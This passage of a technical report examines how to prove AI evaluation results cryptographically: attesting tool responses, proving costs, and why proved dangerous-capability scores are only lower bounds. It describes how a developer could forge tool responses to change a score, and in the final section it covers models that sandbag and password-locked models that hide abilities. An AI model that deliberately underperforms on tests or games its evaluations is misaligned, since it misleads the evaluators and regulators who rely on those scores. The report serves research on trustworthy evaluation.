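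$$y_j=\mathsf{Gen}(W,h_j,r_j),\qquad h_{j+1}=h_j\,\|\,y_j\,\|\,t_j .$$

The proof covers the first equation for every step. Nothing restricts $t_j$, so the developer can put any text there. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee the truth of outside tool outputs. In the design, tool responses are also part of the prover's private data, so outsiders may not even see them.

### How one invented response changes a grade

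Suppose a test measures whether a model can break into computers. A practice server holds a file with the code K7Q2, and the model passes if it reports the code. An honest run has three steps:

1. The model scans the server, and the tool reports an outdated photo gallery program.
2. The model sends the gallery a request that exploits a known flaw, and the server returns the file.
3. The model reports K7Q2, and the grading program gives it a 1.

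To lower the score, the developer replaces the response in step 2 with "Connection timed out". The model tries twice more, gets the same message and reports that it could not reach the file, so its grade is 0. The proof is still valid, because the committed weights do generate the model's output from the text it was given.

The same trick can raise a score. Suppose a developer wants to sell a security product based on a weaker model, and the model's request in step 2 fails. The server returns "Access denied", but the developer replaces that response with the file. The model copies the code from the file into its report and scores 1.

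Even without lying, a developer could influence the result by trying several variants of a tool's response and keeping the one it prefers, as in seed grinding. Many responses contain details that vary from run to run, such as the time of day or the order of search results. Each variation changes the text the model reads next, so it can change everything the model writes afterward, even if the evaluator chose the seeds.

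Evaluators need to ask separately about the origin, freshness and truth of a tool's response. The origin is right if the named source sent the response. The response is fresh if the source sent it in answer to this call, during this run. A forecast that a weather site sent last week has the right origin but isn't fresh, and even a fresh forecast may be false.

Four arrangements can establish where a response came from:

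| Arrangement | Whom outsiders must also trust | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The developer proves the environment's run along with the model's | Nobody, if the proving machine is sound | Files, small programs and databases, smart contracts |
| The tool's operator signs each response | The operator | Services that agree to sign |
| A second party takes part in the web session | The second party and the website | Existing websites |
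| The evaluator or an enclave runs the environment and signs a log | The evaluator, or the maker of the chip | Almost any software |

An evaluation can combine several kinds of proof, but each addition introduces another party that could help the developer cheat. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) prove that a transcript assembled from several kinds of proof is sound against attackers who cannot break any of them. If an agent uses ten services that sign their own responses, a developer needs the help of only one to put invented text in the transcript.

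### A sealed environment inside the proof

If the environment is a program, the developer can prove its run too. Let $e_j$ be the environment's state, meaning the contents of its files and memory. The proof then gets a second equation for each step:

$$(t_j,e_{j+1})=\mathsf{Env}(e_j,y_j).$$

Before the run, the evaluator commits to the program $\mathsf{Env}$ and the starting state $e_0$, and hands them over once the developer has committed to its model. The developer runs each tool call in the environment and proves the run with a general-purpose proving machine such as SP1. The verifier checks that this proof and the model's proof contain the same $y_j$ and $t_j$, and that each state follows from the one before. The environment's clock must be a simple counter, and its random numbers must come from the evaluator. With the weights, seeds and environment fixed, only one transcript is possible.

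The computation needed for the proof depends mainly on how many processor instructions the environment carries out, since the proof contains constraints for each one. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) gives the example of addition, where the constraints must force the result to equal the sum of the two inputs modulo $2^{32}$ because the imitated processor adds that way.

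BlockEden.xyz's *ZKsync Airbender zkVM* (2026) compares three proving machines on one H100 GPU. Airbender proved 21.8 million processor cycles a second, SP1 Turbo 3.45 million and RISC Zero 1.1 million. An ordinary processor core runs roughly three billion instructions a second. At one instruction per cycle, proving one second of its work would take Airbender a little over two minutes, SP1 Turbo about 14 minutes and RISC Zero about 45 minutes. Airbender could therefore prove a file search that takes a hundredth of a second in about 1.4 seconds. Building a large program, which might keep one core busy for ten minutes, would take it about 23 hours to prove on one GPU.

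Decimal arithmetic makes this worse. *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026) measured a program that searches for good investment portfolios. Evaluating the portfolios took 17% of the running time on an ordinary processor but 74% of the cycles in the proving machine, which has no floating-point hardware and must emulate it with many simpler instructions. Tests in which an agent runs scientific simulations or trains a model would have the same problem, and GPU workloads are not feasible for now.

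In some security tests, an evaluator could prove that an agent had broken a program without publishing the attack. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) proved that they knew inputs that trigger real vulnerabilities, including the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, without revealing the inputs. In *ZEE200* (Jo, Kolesnikov and Yang, 2026), a laptop took 1.5 seconds to prove a known bug in the Linux text tool sed, compared with 30.1 seconds for an earlier system. The newer system ran at about 200,000 processor steps a second.

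Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, are an even better fit because their whole environment is already deterministic. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a proof that a secret series of transactions drains a contract. The proof reveals only fingerprints of the blockchain's state before and after the transactions. Proving also takes a manageable amount of computation. Axiom reports that its OpenVM software proves a block of Ethereum transactions in five seconds on average, using four consumer GPUs.

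A sealed environment cannot contain the live internet, a physical laboratory or a person who answers emails. The evaluator can include saved web pages or a scripted correspondent, but has to decide beforehand what the agent might look for.

### Responses signed by the tool's operator

If the tool belongs to somebody else, that operator can sign what it sent. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello for people who want a reliable record of what their agents did. An evaluator could take the owner's place in it:

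1. The evaluator issues an access token for the run, which the agent presents with every call. The token contains the evaluator's public encryption key.
2. The service carries out the call and writes a receipt with hashes of the request and the response, the outcome and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the evaluator can read it, signs it and submits it to a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
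4. The evaluator looks up the token in the log, decrypts the receipts and compares their hashes with the calls and responses in the transcript.

The request's hash keeps the developer from sending the service a different question from the one the model wrote and inserting the genuine answer to that question. A new token for each run keeps the developer from reusing old receipts.

The cryptography adds little overhead. On a laptop, Figuera's software took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one, and each receipt was 467 bytes. These times exclude the network delay of submitting a receipt to a real log, but the submission can happen in the background.

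Sello cannot detect calls that leave no receipt, but an evaluation with a proved model can. The proof establishes which tool calls the model wrote, so the evaluator can see which ones lack receipts. Extra receipts may mean that the developer repeated a call to get a more convenient response. But the log's operator could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten would pass every check. The evaluator can avoid this by reading the whole log or by having services submit to several logs.

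Adoption is a bigger obstacle because services have little reason to sign receipts for other people's agents. Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026.

In several other systems, "receipt" means something weaker. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs the agent signs each tool result with a key that the language model cannot access. This catches cases where the model's output describes an inbox search that never happened. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025), the agent's own software also generates signed receipts automatically. In an evaluation, the developer runs that software and holds the key, so the developer could sign an invented timeout as easily as a real one. For this reason, Song rejects signed receipts for model responses.

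### Proofs about web sessions

Most websites will not sign anything for an evaluator, but nearly all of them use TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. At the start of a TLS session, the server proves its identity with a signature, and the client and server agree on secret keys. Each later message carries a tag computed from the message and a shared key. Whoever runs the client can tell from a correct tag that the server wrote the message, because only the client and server have the key and the client didn't write it. An outsider can't tell which of the two wrote the message, so a recording of the session doesn't prove to anyone else what the server sent.

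In a toy version, a message is a number $m$, the key consists of two secret numbers $a$ and $b$, and the tag is $am+b$ modulo 101. If $a=13$ and $b=20$, the server sends the message 5 with the tag 85. A developer that knows the key can compute the tag for the message 9, which is 36, and claim that the server sent 9 instead.

Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, prevent this by splitting the key. Suppose the developer holds 4 and 6 and the evaluator holds 9 and 14, while the server holds the sums, 13 and 20. The developer can read the message 5 and its tag, but from what it knows, every tag for a 9 is equally likely. It would have to guess, with one chance in 101 in the toy and a negligible chance with real keys. DECO works as follows:

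1. The developer and the evaluator together act as one client. The server runs ordinary TLS and notices nothing.
2. They compute the tag for the request jointly, using a protocol that keeps each side's share of the key secret from the other.
3. The developer receives the encrypted response and sends it to the evaluator, which commits the developer to its contents.
4. Only then does the evaluator reveal its share of the key. The developer checks the tag and either shows the response or proves a statement about it in zero knowledge.

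Over a long-distance connection, opening the session took 2.85 seconds and the request took 2.52 seconds. The zero-knowledge proofs in Zhang and colleagues' three applications took another 3 to 13 seconds.

The developer may reveal only part of a web response, and so could quote it out of context. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank customer who sends customer service a message containing a false balance, views the message on the bank's website and reveals only the line with the balance, which the bank's server did send. An evaluation should therefore commit in advance to the program that turns a web response into the text the model reads, and the proof should cover that program. Grigor and colleagues include such programs in the document that defines an agent, along with the ones that turn the model's words into web requests.

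TLSNotary, an open-source project, offers a similar joint session and, since 2026, a faster alternative. In its proxy mode, the evaluator relays the encrypted traffic between the developer and the website and keeps a copy. Afterwards the developer proves in zero knowledge that the session's keys fit the recorded traffic. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives these times for a request of one kilobyte and a response of two:

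| Connection | Joint session | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |

The joint session is slow mostly because the developer has to upload about 30 megabytes before it starts. An agent that makes 50 small web requests would spend 3 to 12 minutes on them in a joint session and about a minute through a proxy. A larger response of 50 kilobytes adds more than a second in either mode, unless the developer is willing to reveal all of it.

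Proxy mode is faster, but it also assumes that nobody malicious controls the network between the proxy and the website. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) warns that such a person could redirect the connection to a fake server. Some websites also block requests from data centers, where the proxy would probably run. Both modes require trust in the second party, who could help the developer attest sessions that never happened. Outsiders have only that party's signature to rely on. TLSNotary also cannot yet handle sites that require TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, and has paused its work on supporting it.

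Grigor and colleagues used TLSNotary with agents that call their models through a commercial interface. The first message took 15% to 80% longer than a direct call. By the 32nd message, calls took roughly two to eight times as long, because the agent sends the whole conversation to the model each time and the notary has to process all of it. In an evaluation that proves the model separately, only the tool calls would need a notary. The first-message figure is a better estimate of their delay, because tool calls rarely repeat the conversation.

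### An evaluator or enclave that keeps the log

The evaluator can also run the environment while the model stays on the developer's servers. Each tool call goes to the evaluator's machine, which runs it and returns the response. The machine then signs a log entry containing the call, the response, the step number and a hash of the previous entry. When the developer proves the model's steps, the verifier accepts only tool responses that match the signed log.

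This works for almost any software, at its normal speed. It also stops the developer from trying out variants of a response, because the evaluator answers each call once and the developer has no copy of the environment. But outsiders have to trust the evaluator, who could fake a timeout just as the developer could. The evaluator also reads every call, which on a hacking test may include working attacks.

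*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a software relay that could produce such a log. The relay sits between an agent and its tools and signs every call and response. The log entries distinguish calls that the relay rejected before they ran from calls that ran and failed. This would help an evaluator tell whether a low score reflects the model's mistakes or a fault in the test setup.

If neither side trusts the other's computers, they can put the environment in an enclave, a protected area of a chip that signs a statement of which software it ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) loaded an entire benchmark into one. The auditor and the model's owner each sent their part in encrypted form. The enclave ran the test, then signed and published the result with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

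Their enclave had no GPU, so running Llama-3.1-8B in it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores outside an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. If the developer proves the model's steps, the model can run outside the enclave and only the tools have to run inside it. The relevant comparison is then between the two processor prices, which shows that the enclave roughly doubles the cost.

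An enclave can also relay requests to outside websites. In Grigor and colleagues' tests, this added at most about 20% to the time of a call, much less than a notary adds. But the relay handles the requests unencrypted, so a flaw in the chip could expose passwords. Attackers have extracted signing keys from enclaves before, and a developer with such a key could sign false logs.

### Genuine responses that are stale or false

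A proof about a web session stays valid indefinitely, and Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't stop anyone from reusing an old one. The evaluator can prevent this by supplying a random number that the software must include in each request, for instance as an extra field in the web address. Song's design has clients send such a number to prevent a provider from replaying old model responses. The number shows that the session is new, but the website may still answer with an old stored page.

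Even a fresh response from an honest source can be false. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an example from MedAgentBench, a test in which agents work with simulated medical records. When an agent tries to add an entry, the environment replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code changes the record. The MedAgentBench paper documents this simplification, but the agent is not told about it, and the grading program accepts the message as evidence of success. A proof of the environment's run would confirm that the environment produced the message, but the score would still show only that the agent sent a suitable request.

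In tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, a tool for adding mobile data is supposed to refuse suspended phone lines, but its programmers had disabled the check. In AgentDojo, at least five of the 25 tools that change something behave differently from their descriptions. Bellibatlu and colleagues found some of these defects with a program that tests each tool against a formal version of its description by comparing the environment before and after a call. An evaluator could run such a check before committing to an environment, but a clean result would be weak evidence that the tools match their descriptions, because the program missed most of the defects that the researchers planted.

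When a test uses live websites, the developer may also control what they contain. The developer could put up a page that contains the answer to a task, or edit a public wiki an hour before the run. Every proof about the session would still be valid, because the website did send that data. *Trusted Compute Units* (2025) makes the related point that proofs of TLS sessions do not cover the computation that produced the data.

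An evaluator can limit this by fixing a list of permitted sites in advance, or by replacing the live web with saved pages it has checked. But an agent may then fail because a page it needed wasn't saved. On a test for dangerous capabilities, that failure makes the model look safer than it is.

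## What it costs to prove an evaluation

Proving a model's exam answer takes far more computation than generating it, and an agent's transcript can be a hundred times as long. The developer has to pay for GPU time and memory, and for a one-time commitment to the model's weights. The auditor then has to download and check the proofs.

### The cost of one proof

The basic measure is GPU time per token, counting tokens in both the question and the answer. Razzaq reports that FlashProve takes 221 to 226 seconds on one H100 GPU to prove a batch of 24 texts with 1,024 tokens each, or about 110 tokens a second. Proving a single text takes about 59 seconds. In a full batch, each proof takes almost four times as long to arrive but uses only about nine seconds of GPU time. Nobody is waiting for a reply during an evaluation, so the developer can fill every batch. Batches of 64 reach 123 tokens a second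 but are unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Overhead is proving time divided by the time the model normally takes on the same text. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of a server with eight H100s, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. According to Song, this comparison uses the time the server takes to process input text. Models process input much faster than they generate output, so the overhead should be lower for tests with long answers.

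Sable's figures show that proving takes less time relative to running the model when more of the text is the model's answer. It takes 92.5 seconds to prove a text of 4,096 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B. When only 16 of those tokens are the answer, Solberg finds that proving takes 50 times as long as running his integer version and about 90 times as long as a common 8-bit server. If 3,600 of the tokens were the answer, generating them at his server's 428 tokens a second would take about 8.4 seconds of GPU time, and the proof would take about 11 times as long.

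Memory limits the length of the text. For Sable, proving one text of 16,384 tokens takes 72 gibibytes of GPU memory and 175 gibibytes of host memory. A text of twice that length did not fit on the 96-gigabyte GPU, and neither did a batch of eight 4,096-token texts.

The developer has to commit to the weights once per model. This takes FlashProve 39 minutes for 400 billion parameters, or about six seconds per billion. zkLLM took 76 seconds per billion, and Liang and colleagues report 124 to 142 seconds for their system. At their rate, a model with 400 billion parameters would take 14 to 16 hours. The difference matters to a developer that evaluates many variants, because each needs its own commitment. Committing to 27 variants of that size would take FlashProve about 17.5 hours.

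FlashProve's proofs are 18.8 megabytes each, and an auditor also downloads 6.5 megabytes once per commitment. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an auditor with many proofs should check a separate proof on each thread. If the threads don't slow each other down, checking 24 proofs this way takes about 21 seconds, compared with nearly seven minutes for checking them one at a time on all 24 threads. Sable's proofs for Qwen2.5-32B are 141 to 362 megabytes and take 19 to 40 seconds to check on one core.

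Recursion can make proofs much smaller. Wang used recursion in ZK-DeepSeek, a version of the DeepSeek model adapted for proofs, to keep the proof the same size however long the computation is. Solberg estimates that a first layer of recursion would add about 10% to Sable's proving time.

### Comparing the systems

Attestable, a startup that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, has published the fastest figures for a long text. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which draws on the company's technical post, the proofs are 4.6 to 8.3 megabytes and take less than a second to check. The system turns matrix multiplications into 8-bit integer operations and proves the remaining steps in floating point.

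| System | Model and GPU | Text proved | Tokens per second | Zero-knowledge | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 110 | yes | one next token per text |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, RTX PRO 6000 | 1 × 4,096 | 44 | no | the whole answer, with sampling and stopping |
| Sable | same | 4 × 4,096 | 65 | no | four such answers |
| Sable | same | 1 × 16,384 | 41 | no | the whole answer |
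| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, H100 | 4 × 4K | 77 | yes, according to the company | inference with 8-bit matrix products |
| Attestable | same | 1 × 16K | 53 | yes, according to the company | same |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B, A100 | 2,048 | 2.6 | yes | one pass through an approximated model |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | not fixed | 1.4 | yes | every generated token |

The speeds are hard to compare because the proofs cover different things. Almost all of FlashProve's 110 tokens a second are tokens the model reads. Each text of 1,024 tokens yields a proof of only one new token, so under the default setting FlashProve proves one answer token about every nine seconds. DeepProve covers every generated token, but for much smaller models. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines.

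Some published speeds also lack important details. Solberg could not convert zkGPT's 21.8 seconds for GPT-2 to a time per token, because its developers don't give the number of tokens. *NanoZK* measured complete transformer blocks only up to a width of 128, and its figure for GPT-2, which is six times as wide, is a projection. noze notes that Attestable has not named its proof system, and that as of August 12 nobody outside the company could rerun its benchmarks. Auditors therefore can't assess the system's security, and a developer can't yet base an evaluation on it.

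To adjust for the size of the model, one can divide the proving time $T$ by the number of tokens $n$ and the number of parameters $P$ that each token uses:

$$c=\frac{T}{P\,n}.$$

Solberg calculates that proving takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per token and active parameter for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve, and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. Attestable's speeds work out to 0.42 to 0.61. zkLLM is slower partly because it ran on an older GPU. The figures for the three recent systems are surprisingly close, given how much their proofs differ, and suggest a rule of thumb of half a picosecond. At that rate, a system would prove about 20 tokens a second for a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token.

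The rule fails for mixtures of experts that use very few parameters per token. Sable takes 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B, because the work on attention and on the commitment to all 30 billion weights does not shrink when fewer experts are used. Batching helps here because four texts take only 2.15 times as long as one.

### Multiple-choice and mathematics tests

Solberg calculates prices at a public rate of $2.50 per GPU-hour, which makes a 4,096-token Sable proof cost 6.4 cents. The estimates below use the same rate for all systems, although an H100 may cost more.

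If all of MMLU's 14,042 questions fit into FlashProve's 1,024-token window, the developer needs 586 batches. Proving them takes about 36 hours on one H100 and costs $91, a trivial expense for a developer that has trained a frontier model. The proofs total 264 gigabytes, and an auditor with 24 threads could check them in about 3.4 hours.

Most GSM8K prompts are too long for that window. Sable could prove all 1,319 answers in at most 34 hours for about $85, even if each took as long to prove as a 4,096-token text. But this works only for open models, since Sable's proofs leak weights. Proving ten sampled answers per problem would multiply the cost by ten. The sampling itself adds only 304 table lookups to the 108 billion in a 4,096-token proof.

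### Two larger tests

At 110 tokens a second, long answers and agent tasks look affordable too:

- 500 questions with 8,000 tokens each make 4 million tokens. Proving them takes about 10 GPU-hours and costs $25.
- 100 agent tasks with 2 million tokens each make 200 million tokens. Proving them takes three GPU-weeks and costs about $1,260. With 100 GPUs, the developer could finish in five hours.

Both estimates are far too optimistic. Neither kind of text fits into FlashProve's window, and the default setting requires a separate proof for every answer token. Suppose each of the 500 questions is 500 tokens long and each answer is 7,500. The developer would then need 3.75 million proofs for texts averaging about 4,250 tokens, or 16 billion tokens in total. Proving them would take 4.6 years instead of ten hours. FlashProve's looser optional setting would need only one proof per answer.

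The estimates also ignore that the cost of attention grows with the square of the text's length. Solberg's measurements show how much this matters. Sable proved four texts of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds but needed 398 seconds for one text of 16,384. The number of tokens is the same, but the long text has four times as many attention scores. Together with the 92.5 seconds for a single short text, this gives a rough formula for Qwen2.5-32B:

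$$T(n)\approx 39+10.1\,n+0.717\,n^2\ \text{seconds},$$

where $n$ is the length in thousands of tokens. The first term is fixed work, the second grows with the number of tokens, and the third is attention. Attention overtakes the second term at about 14,000 tokens.

For a text of 8,000 tokens, the formula gives a proving time of 166 seconds, so the 500 answers would take 23 hours and cost $58. For 2 million tokens it gives 33 days, over 99% of it spent on attention, so the 100 agent tasks would take about nine GPU-years and cost $200,000. The 2-million-token estimate extrapolates to 122 times the length of the longest text that Solberg proved, and no current prover could hold such a text in memory. Proofs would be much cheaper for models that restrict attention to nearby tokens.

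If a model judges the answers and they stay hidden, the judge's run must be proved too. A judge as large as the tested model roughly doubles the proving work, because it has to read the whole answer. At the speed of Liao and colleagues' reward-model proofs, proving 500 scores would take 7 to 29 hours, even for much shorter answers.

### Which tokens to count

Few evaluators publish how many tokens their tests use, and counts for the same agent run can differ widely depending on the counting method. An agent resends its conversation at every step, so a provider that adds up the input of all the calls counts the early tokens many times. The server usually caches its earlier calculations instead of repeating them. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a coding benchmark with contexts of over a million tokens, in which the cache supplies more than 95% of the input.

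A prover works from the finished transcript, so it has to process each token only once. If the 2 million tokens in the agent example were the total input of all calls, and 95% came from the cache, the transcript would have only about 100,000 tokens. The formula gives a proof time of 2.3 hours for that transcript, instead of 33 days. All 100 tasks would take about 9.5 GPU-days and cost $570. A single pass is not enough if the agent deletes or summarizes earlier parts of the conversation to save space, because the model then has to read the new version from the start and the proof has to cover that run as well.

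The formula gives a proving time of about 38 minutes for a real agent transcript, such as one of the 49,400-token coding records that Peng and colleagues used to test judges. Proving a hundred of these would take 64 hours and cost $159, if the prover had enough memory.

Some agent projects are far larger. SiliconANGLE reports that several dozen of Anthropic's agents wrote 6 billion tokens while formalizing Wiles' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even at 110 tokens a second, and without counting attention, proving that output would take 1.7 GPU-years and cost about $38,000. Anyone can check the mathematical proof with a computer, so proving the output would be necessary only to show which model wrote it.

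### What developers can prove now

| Test | GPU time | Price | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with FlashProve | 36 hours | $91 | nothing, for questions that fit the window |
| GSM8K, with Sable | at most 34 hours | at most $85 | Sable reveals the weights over time |
| 500 answers of 8,000 tokens, with Sable | about 23 hours | $58 | same |
| 100 transcripts of 49,400 tokens | about 64 hours | $159 | texts too long for the GPU |
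| 100 transcripts of 2 million tokens | about 9 years | $200,000 | length and cost |

It is now affordable to prove the results of multiple-choice tests with short questions for a confidential model. Proving written answers of up to about 16,000 tokens is just as affordable for open models, but for confidential models it requires a zero-knowledge system that covers whole answers, which Attestable may already have. Proving the results of tests of agents on long tasks is not yet practical, and evaluators rely on these tests to find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or do research by itself.

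### Auditing a fixed number of items

Full proofs for a random sample of answers save the most on large tests, because the sample doesn't have to grow with the test. If 5% of the answers are false, 59 proofs give a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the test has 500 questions or 14,042. For MMLU, proving 59 answers instead of all of them cuts the proving time from 36 hours to 11 minutes and the auditor's download from 264 gigabytes to 1.1. If only 1% of the answers are false, the same chance of detection takes 299 proofs, or about 48 minutes.

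Auditing a fixed sample reduces computation least on small tests with long tasks, where the reduction is most needed. If the results of five out of 100 agent tasks are false, the auditor has to draw 45 of the 100 for the same 95% chance of catching at least one. That cuts the computation by a little more than half, so the extreme example would still take about four GPU-years instead of nine. Auditing also doesn't relax the limit on length, since every task in the sample has to fit into the prover's memory.

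### What would lower the cost

Better software for today's GPUs can probably make proving only about twice as fast. Before building Sable, Solberg estimated from the GPU's specifications how long each operation should take. The finished prover took 2.45 times as long as estimated for one text of 4,096 tokens and 1.56 times as long for one of 16,384. Much of the gap at the shorter length comes from thousands of small steps that have to run one after another, and larger batches reduce this gap.

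A faster proof of attention would help more, especially for agents. Even at 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues found that softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time for models of one to two billion parameters. Song reports a method for proving attention over long texts that reduces the growth in overhead by more than two orders of magnitude, but it is part of a system that checks only a random part of the computation.

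Splitting a proof among several machines, as DeepProve does, reduces the memory each machine needs but not the total work. A full-proof system for large models that split proofs this way could handle the 49,400-token coding transcripts at the estimated $1.59 each.

Evaluators can also shorten the prompts in their tests. Eight solved examples take up most of each GSM8K prompt, and the prover processes them again for every problem. Modern models can usually solve such problems without examples, so leaving the examples out would reduce the computation needed to prove the test, though its scores would no longer be comparable with older ones.

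## Why a proved dangerous-capability score is only a lower bound

Leaving the solved examples out of a prompt reduces the computation needed for a proof, but it can also lower the score. The prompt is part of elicitation, the methods an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do, which also include the tools, the fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) and the number of attempts. A developer wants a high score on a mathematics test and so has a strong incentive to pick the elicitation that works best. But the developer would like a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and a weak elicitation gives one that can still be validly proved.

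### The argument

Let $s(W,e)$ be the share of tasks that a model with weights $W$ completes on average under elicitation $e$. An elicitation may include a recipe for changing $W$ before the test, since fine-tuning produces new weights. Let $E_B$ be the set of all elicitations that someone with budget $B$ could carry out. The model's capability at that budget is the highest score that any of them reaches:

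$$\mathrm{Cap}_B(W)=\max_{e\in E_B}s(W,e).$$

A proof covers one elicitation, $e_0$. If $e_0$ is within the budget, the maximum is at least as large as its score, so

$$s(W,e_0)\le \mathrm{Cap}_B(W).$$

The difference between the two sides is the elicitation gap.

Suppose a developer proves that its model completes 12% of a set of hacking tasks, and the regulatory limit is 20%. An evaluator then runs the same committed weights with better tools, and the developer has to prove the new score of 35%. Both proofs are correct, and the second shows that the model is over the limit. The first didn't show that it was under, because a low score doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities that better tools would reveal.

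*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations in general give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to rule out a better elicitation method. Proving that a reported score is genuine doesn't remove this limitation.

### When even the lower bound fails

The inequality applies to the average score over many runs, but a proof covers only one. If a model completes 30% of 200 tasks, and the tasks represent a larger set of similar ones, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. The lower bound at 95% confidence is about 25%.

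Extra attempts at the same tasks reduce the standard error less than the number of results suggests. Three attempts at each of 200 tasks give 600 results, which would cut the standard error to 1.9 points if they were independent. But if the model always completes some tasks and never completes the others, the extra attempts add no information and the error stays at 3.2 points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) allows for this by resampling whole questions, each with all its attempts, to calculate confidence intervals.

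Some other errors can inflate the score, and a larger test would not correct them. If the answers leaked into the training data, the model may recall them but fail on new tasks of the same kind. A judge may mark wrong answers as correct, and a developer that chose the random seeds can get a high score from a model that succeeds only occasionally. Developers rarely want to inflate a dangerous-capability score, but one that sells security software might.

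The elicitation method also has to be one that an attacker could use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, this added 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. An attacker who doesn't know the answer can't give the model that feedback. Even the score without feedback is generous, because it counts a question as solved if any submission was right. The problem is smaller for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked.

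### How much better elicitation can raise a score

The largest gains come from a better scaffold, the program that runs a model as an agent and controls how it plans and uses tools. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory errors in software. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

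Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a test that requires web browsing and reading files. He ran five models on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. This gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, so elicitation gaps may not shrink as models improve.

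More compute at test time can also raise scores. McFadyen and colleagues gave models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow and measured whether scores were still rising at the new limit. They report average gains in percentage points, but give no such figure for the two hacking tests.

| Test | Usual limit, tokens | New limit, tokens | Gain | Models still improving at the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
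| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | some |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |
| 71 short hacking challenges | – | 50 million | – | all ten |
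| The Last Ones (a simulated network attack) | – | 100 million | – | three of five |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. On the short hacking challenges, none of the ten models had reached its best score after 50 million tokens, so even tests that used this many tokens gave only lower bounds.

A developer that has to prove its scores will probably test its model with shorter transcripts, because long ones are slow to prove, and the proved score may then be lower than an unproved one for the same model. In this study, the software replaced the earlier part of a transcript with a summary once the transcript passed 130,000 tokens. By the rough formula for Sable, proving a single text of that length would take about 3.7 hours, if it fitted into memory.

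Rare successes are also easy to miss. If a model completes a task 2% of the time, an attacker who can recognize success has an 87% chance of getting one within 100 attempts. An evaluator who tries the task ten times will usually see only failures. Ten failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26%.

### Models that hide an ability

Better prompts and tools may not reveal a model's full ability if it deliberately does worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) gives several ways this could arise. A developer could train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests, or cause the failure by accident with a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. A model might also sandbag for strategic reasons of its own. In each case, the committed weights do produce the low score.

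Most experiments use password-locked models, which researchers train to fail unless the prompt contains a password. The password lets them measure exactly how much ability the model is hiding. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Greenblatt and colleagues introduced these models in 2024 and found that fine-tuning reliably restored the ability. In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting could also work, but only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks. Adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal numbers failed.

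Le and colleagues password-locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Without the password, accuracy on school science questions fell by 77 to 98 points. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the loss, as did a method that needs less compute, which leaves the weights unchanged and sets a few internal quantities to the values they have when the model answers honestly. An adjustment fitted on school science even restored hidden knowledge of hazardous biology.

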